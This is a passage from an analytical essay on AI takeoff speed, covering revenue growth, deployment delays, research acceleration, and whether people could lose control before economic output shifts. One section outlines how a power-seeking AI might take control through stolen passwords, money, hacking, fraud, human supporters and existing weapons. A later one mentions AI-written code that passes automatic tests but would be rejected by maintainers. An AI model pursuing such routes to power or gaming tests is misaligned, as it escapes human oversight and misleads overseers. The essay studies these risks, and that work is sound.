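Revenue gives a rough idea of *g* today. Willison, citing the Financial Times, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion in May 2026 and $65 billion in July, and OpenAI's at over $40 billion. If Anthropic kept growing at that rate for a year, its revenue would increase sevenfold, but the rate may well not last, and some of the growth was probably taken from competitors. Together the two companies earn less than a tenth of a percent of world output. If their combined revenue tripled every year, it would take a little over six years to match current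 world output.

Christiano expected the size of this revenue to settle much of the dispute. If AI earns tens of trillions of dollars a year before it becomes transformative, he thinks takeoff will very likely be slow by his definition. If it earns only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer depends on how one values speculative investment in AI. Revenue is still in the lower range.

### How delays can make takeoff more abrupt

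Delays are most likely to produce a jump if they last for a while and then disappear. Suppose an AI makes ten discoveries in 2028. The first will take one year to reach people, the second two years, and so on up to ten. One arrives each year from 2029 to 2031. Then a much better AI cuts all the remaining waits to a year at most, and the other seven arrive by the end of 2032.

The same thing can happen to total output. In the next table, AI output starts at 0.01 and could quadruple every year. In the middle column, a barrier limits it to growing 2.5-fold a year. In the last column, the barrier disappears after the third year, and AI output catches up with its potential during the fourth.

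| Year | Total output, no barrier | Barrier stays | Barrier disappears after year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 3.56 | 1.39 | 3.56 |

Without a barrier, output grows by a factor of 2.2 in the last year. With a barrier that disappears, output grows more slowly in the earlier years and then by a factor of 3.1 in the last year. A barrier that lasts therefore makes takeoff more gradual, but one that disappears makes it more abrupt than if there had been no barrier.

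How much of the backlog could arrive at once depends on what is holding it back. A government can change a licensing law in a day, and an AI that connects itself to a company's records could do years of integration work in a week. If only software has to change, a large backlog of unused ability could come into use almost immediately, as happened on a small scale when ChatGPT began choosing "thinking" models for its users. But if regulators approved ten new batteries at once, manufacturers would still need ten production lines, and the kiln makers would still have their two-year backlog of orders. The most abrupt changes are therefore likely to come in office work and other services that run on computers people already own.

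Tom Davidson's exception, that AI well above human level might remove delays by itself, makes this more likely. Such an AI would arrive when the backlog of unused work from weaker systems was largest. But it would have to remove the barriers to deployment as well as design better products, and in medicine or construction those barriers include the need for other people's consent.

### Whether people could lose control before output moves

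Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks the argument about output is a distraction. He is most concerned with what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This would probably be a drawn-out period. AI needs certain abilities to speed up growth and certain abilities to take control, and each effect follows after its own delay, so the two may not happen together. Kokotajlo expects the loss of control to come first, because an AI seeking power only has to neutralise its opponents, while an AI that raises output has to change how most of the economy works.

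Kokotajlo draws a parallel with European colonization. By 1700, European powers ruled much of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and world growth picked up noticeably only around 1850. By then, people in the conquered countries had long since lost control of their future. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy, and with good reason, because those conquests took about two centuries and the conquerors had ordinary human abilities.

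Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, describes a more extreme case he calls "FOOM". As Sarma and colleagues summarize it, a single project's abilities rapidly outgrow those of the rest of the world. If that took weeks, it would be over before statistical offices published that quarter's figures.

An AI would need physical means as well as intelligence to take power. It runs on chips in a building that needs electricity, cooling and repairs, and for now people provide all three. If it killed those people before it had enough robots to replace them, it would soon stop running. Cotra's example of how AI might drive humanity extinct is an AI that can easily make a superplague and then survive on self-replicating nanocomputers. Someone or something would have to test and make both, and the nanocomputers would need an industry that doesn't exist.

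Deployment delays are a good argument against sudden extinction, but a weaker one against a loss of control. An AI might not need new weapons if it could use existing ones. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with about a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies. An AI with money, stolen passwords and human supporters could also work through people and equipment already in place. Hacking and fraud face few of the delays that slow useful products, and armies may voluntarily put AI in charge of weapons.

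Slow deployment offers some protection, mainly by limiting how many robots, factories and weapons AI controls. Growth in output gives little warning of the danger, so it would be more useful to watch which networks, bank accounts and machines AI systems can operate without a person's approval. Kokotajlo didn't persuade Christiano, who still expected growth to accelerate first.

### Whether slow deployment also slows AI itself

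So far, AI capabilities have improved regardless of how quickly the rest of the world adapted to them. But AI companies depend on the rest of the world, especially for chips, electricity, money and information about how well their systems work.

Chips and electricity matter most if progress depends on building more data centres. The memory shortage shows that factory capacity can limit supply, though it affects AI companies less than other buyers. Slow adoption would also reduce the revenue that pays for chips, but so far revenue has grown very quickly even though only a quarter of American businesses use AI.

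AI might also improve through better software alone. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this case by holding the number of chips and human researchers fixed. In the model, progress speeds up by itself only if both capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) and efficiency (the amount of research AI does per unit of computing power) improve fast enough. Capability has to improve because the tasks that still need humans limit progress. But as AI takes on more tasks, an AI company has to spread the same computing power across them, so efficiency has to improve too.

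Tadepalli estimates how many times capability and efficiency each double when total research effort doubles. A number above 1 means that each round of research produces more than enough improvement to sustain the next. His estimate is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 percent interval for efficiency of 0.45 to 2.52. A self-sustaining acceleration happens in 49 percent of his simulations, which is close to even odds. The model doesn't count the computing power that researchers need to train new models or run experiments, and a shortage of chips could still limit progress in either of these ways.

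Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, looks at the time it takes to go once round the loop, from one AI to the better AI it helps to build. Economists often describe the loop with the equation

rate of improvement = *k* × *A*^*r*

where *A* is the AI's ability and *k* is a constant. If *r* is above 1, ability becomes infinite on a definite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that this can happen only if the time for one trip round the loop shrinks towards zero. If the first trip takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, there is no limit to the number of trips within two years. But if no trip can take less than a month, the AI completes only five in that time. Progress could still be faster than exponential, since each trip might bring a larger improvement than the last, but it would have no vertical jump.

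Deployment delays determine how long some of these feedback loops take. Developers can test a better training program within days or months. A better chip design has to wait for a factory, and Micron's New York plant will take seven years from announcement to first product. Loops that pass through the physical world are therefore likely to produce fast growth rather than an explosion in weeks, at least until robots can build factories much faster than people do.

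### Learning from the real world

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) makes a stronger claim about the link between deployment and capability. Reed argues that automating AI research won't quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything, because AI gets good at what it can practise. An AI can learn programming from the programs that programmers leave behind, but most other workers leave only descriptions of what they did. Training an AI on those descriptions is like teaching it chess from commentary without showing it any games.

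In his view, a better learning method wouldn't help if the necessary data don't exist. Simulation wouldn't help either, because an AI in a data centre would have no way to check whether its simulated customers or voters behaved like real ones. Its scores on its own tests would keep rising without real progress. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. There is some evidence of this problem even in programming. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests.

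If Reed is right, AI in general can't progress quickly for long while spreading slowly. Companies would have to deploy their systems widely to improve them, and people would see the improvements as they happened. Slow deployment would then make both capability takeoff and impact takeoff more gradual.

Some evidence supports the first half of his argument. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. This shows that data matter a great deal. But the better data came mostly from collecting and filtering text on the web, so the experiment doesn't show that companies must deploy AI throughout the economy to get such data.

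AI companies can also get feedback without waiting for wider deployment. They can pay experts, run laboratories, or start a small business and let an AI manage it. Reed accepts that a company could recreate parts of the economy for itself, though he expects this to be slow and expensive. An AI might also learn so quickly on the job that it would need only a few weeks in each new field. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such an AI without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

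Reed allows exceptions for mathematics, programming and much of hacking, which AI can practise inside a data centre with reliable feedback. His argument therefore gives some reassurance about an AI that could run a country or a drug company from its first day, but much less about one that finds flaws in everybody's software.

### How fast AI research is speeding up

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which is unusually direct evidence of how fast capabilities are improving. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the further training that turns it into a product. METR's analysis of 13 models, all tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards,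 7.1 times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probabilities that its models give to the correct next piece of text used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by about 17 percent.

The result looks like the beginning of a discontinuity, and AI doing AI research is one possible cause. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this part of training and solved the problem only around March 2026. The graph may instead show two years of ordinary human research taking effect at once. Consistent with this explanation, Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model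 was far more capable. The same post reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it.

Most of the progress in those three years came from later stages of training, which the loss doesn't capture. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models that had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Broader measures don't show the sharp bend of 2026 either. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation for the gap between loss and capability, which is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers.

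Those broader measures did speed up earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment page started in 2024, adds that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If each company sped up once, when it learned to train reasoning models well, Anthropic's later acceleration needn't mean that AI has begun to improve itself.

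METR tried to measure that directly at Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave its evaluators access to internal evidence, then removed most of what they had found informative from the published version. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports METR's estimate that AI caused 80 percent of the speed-up in Anthropic's research over the past year. He argues that the true share is below half, because a company with more productive researchers has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. In the model he uses,

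progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. If he is right, the supply of chips already limits how much AI can speed up AI research, and delays in building factories and power plants slow capability growth more than METR's figure implies.

On this evidence, AI is improving quickly and probably faster than before, but nobody has shown that the acceleration sustains itself. Progress still passes through intermediate levels, which outsiders can observe as long as companies keep publishing them.

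Pachocki published his figures partly to propose a new delay, in which AI companies would agree on limits to pretraining loss and not go past each one until they were better at understanding and monitoring their systems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic with the company's own loss curve and some reservations. As Lorica summarises these reservations, companies might rely more on the later stages of training, or spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. In the second case, the improvements would accumulate while the limit was in place and could all take effect together when it was lifted. A limit on capability would give people time to prepare, unlike a slow factory or drug trial, but its designers would have to decide how quickly to release the accumulated improvements.
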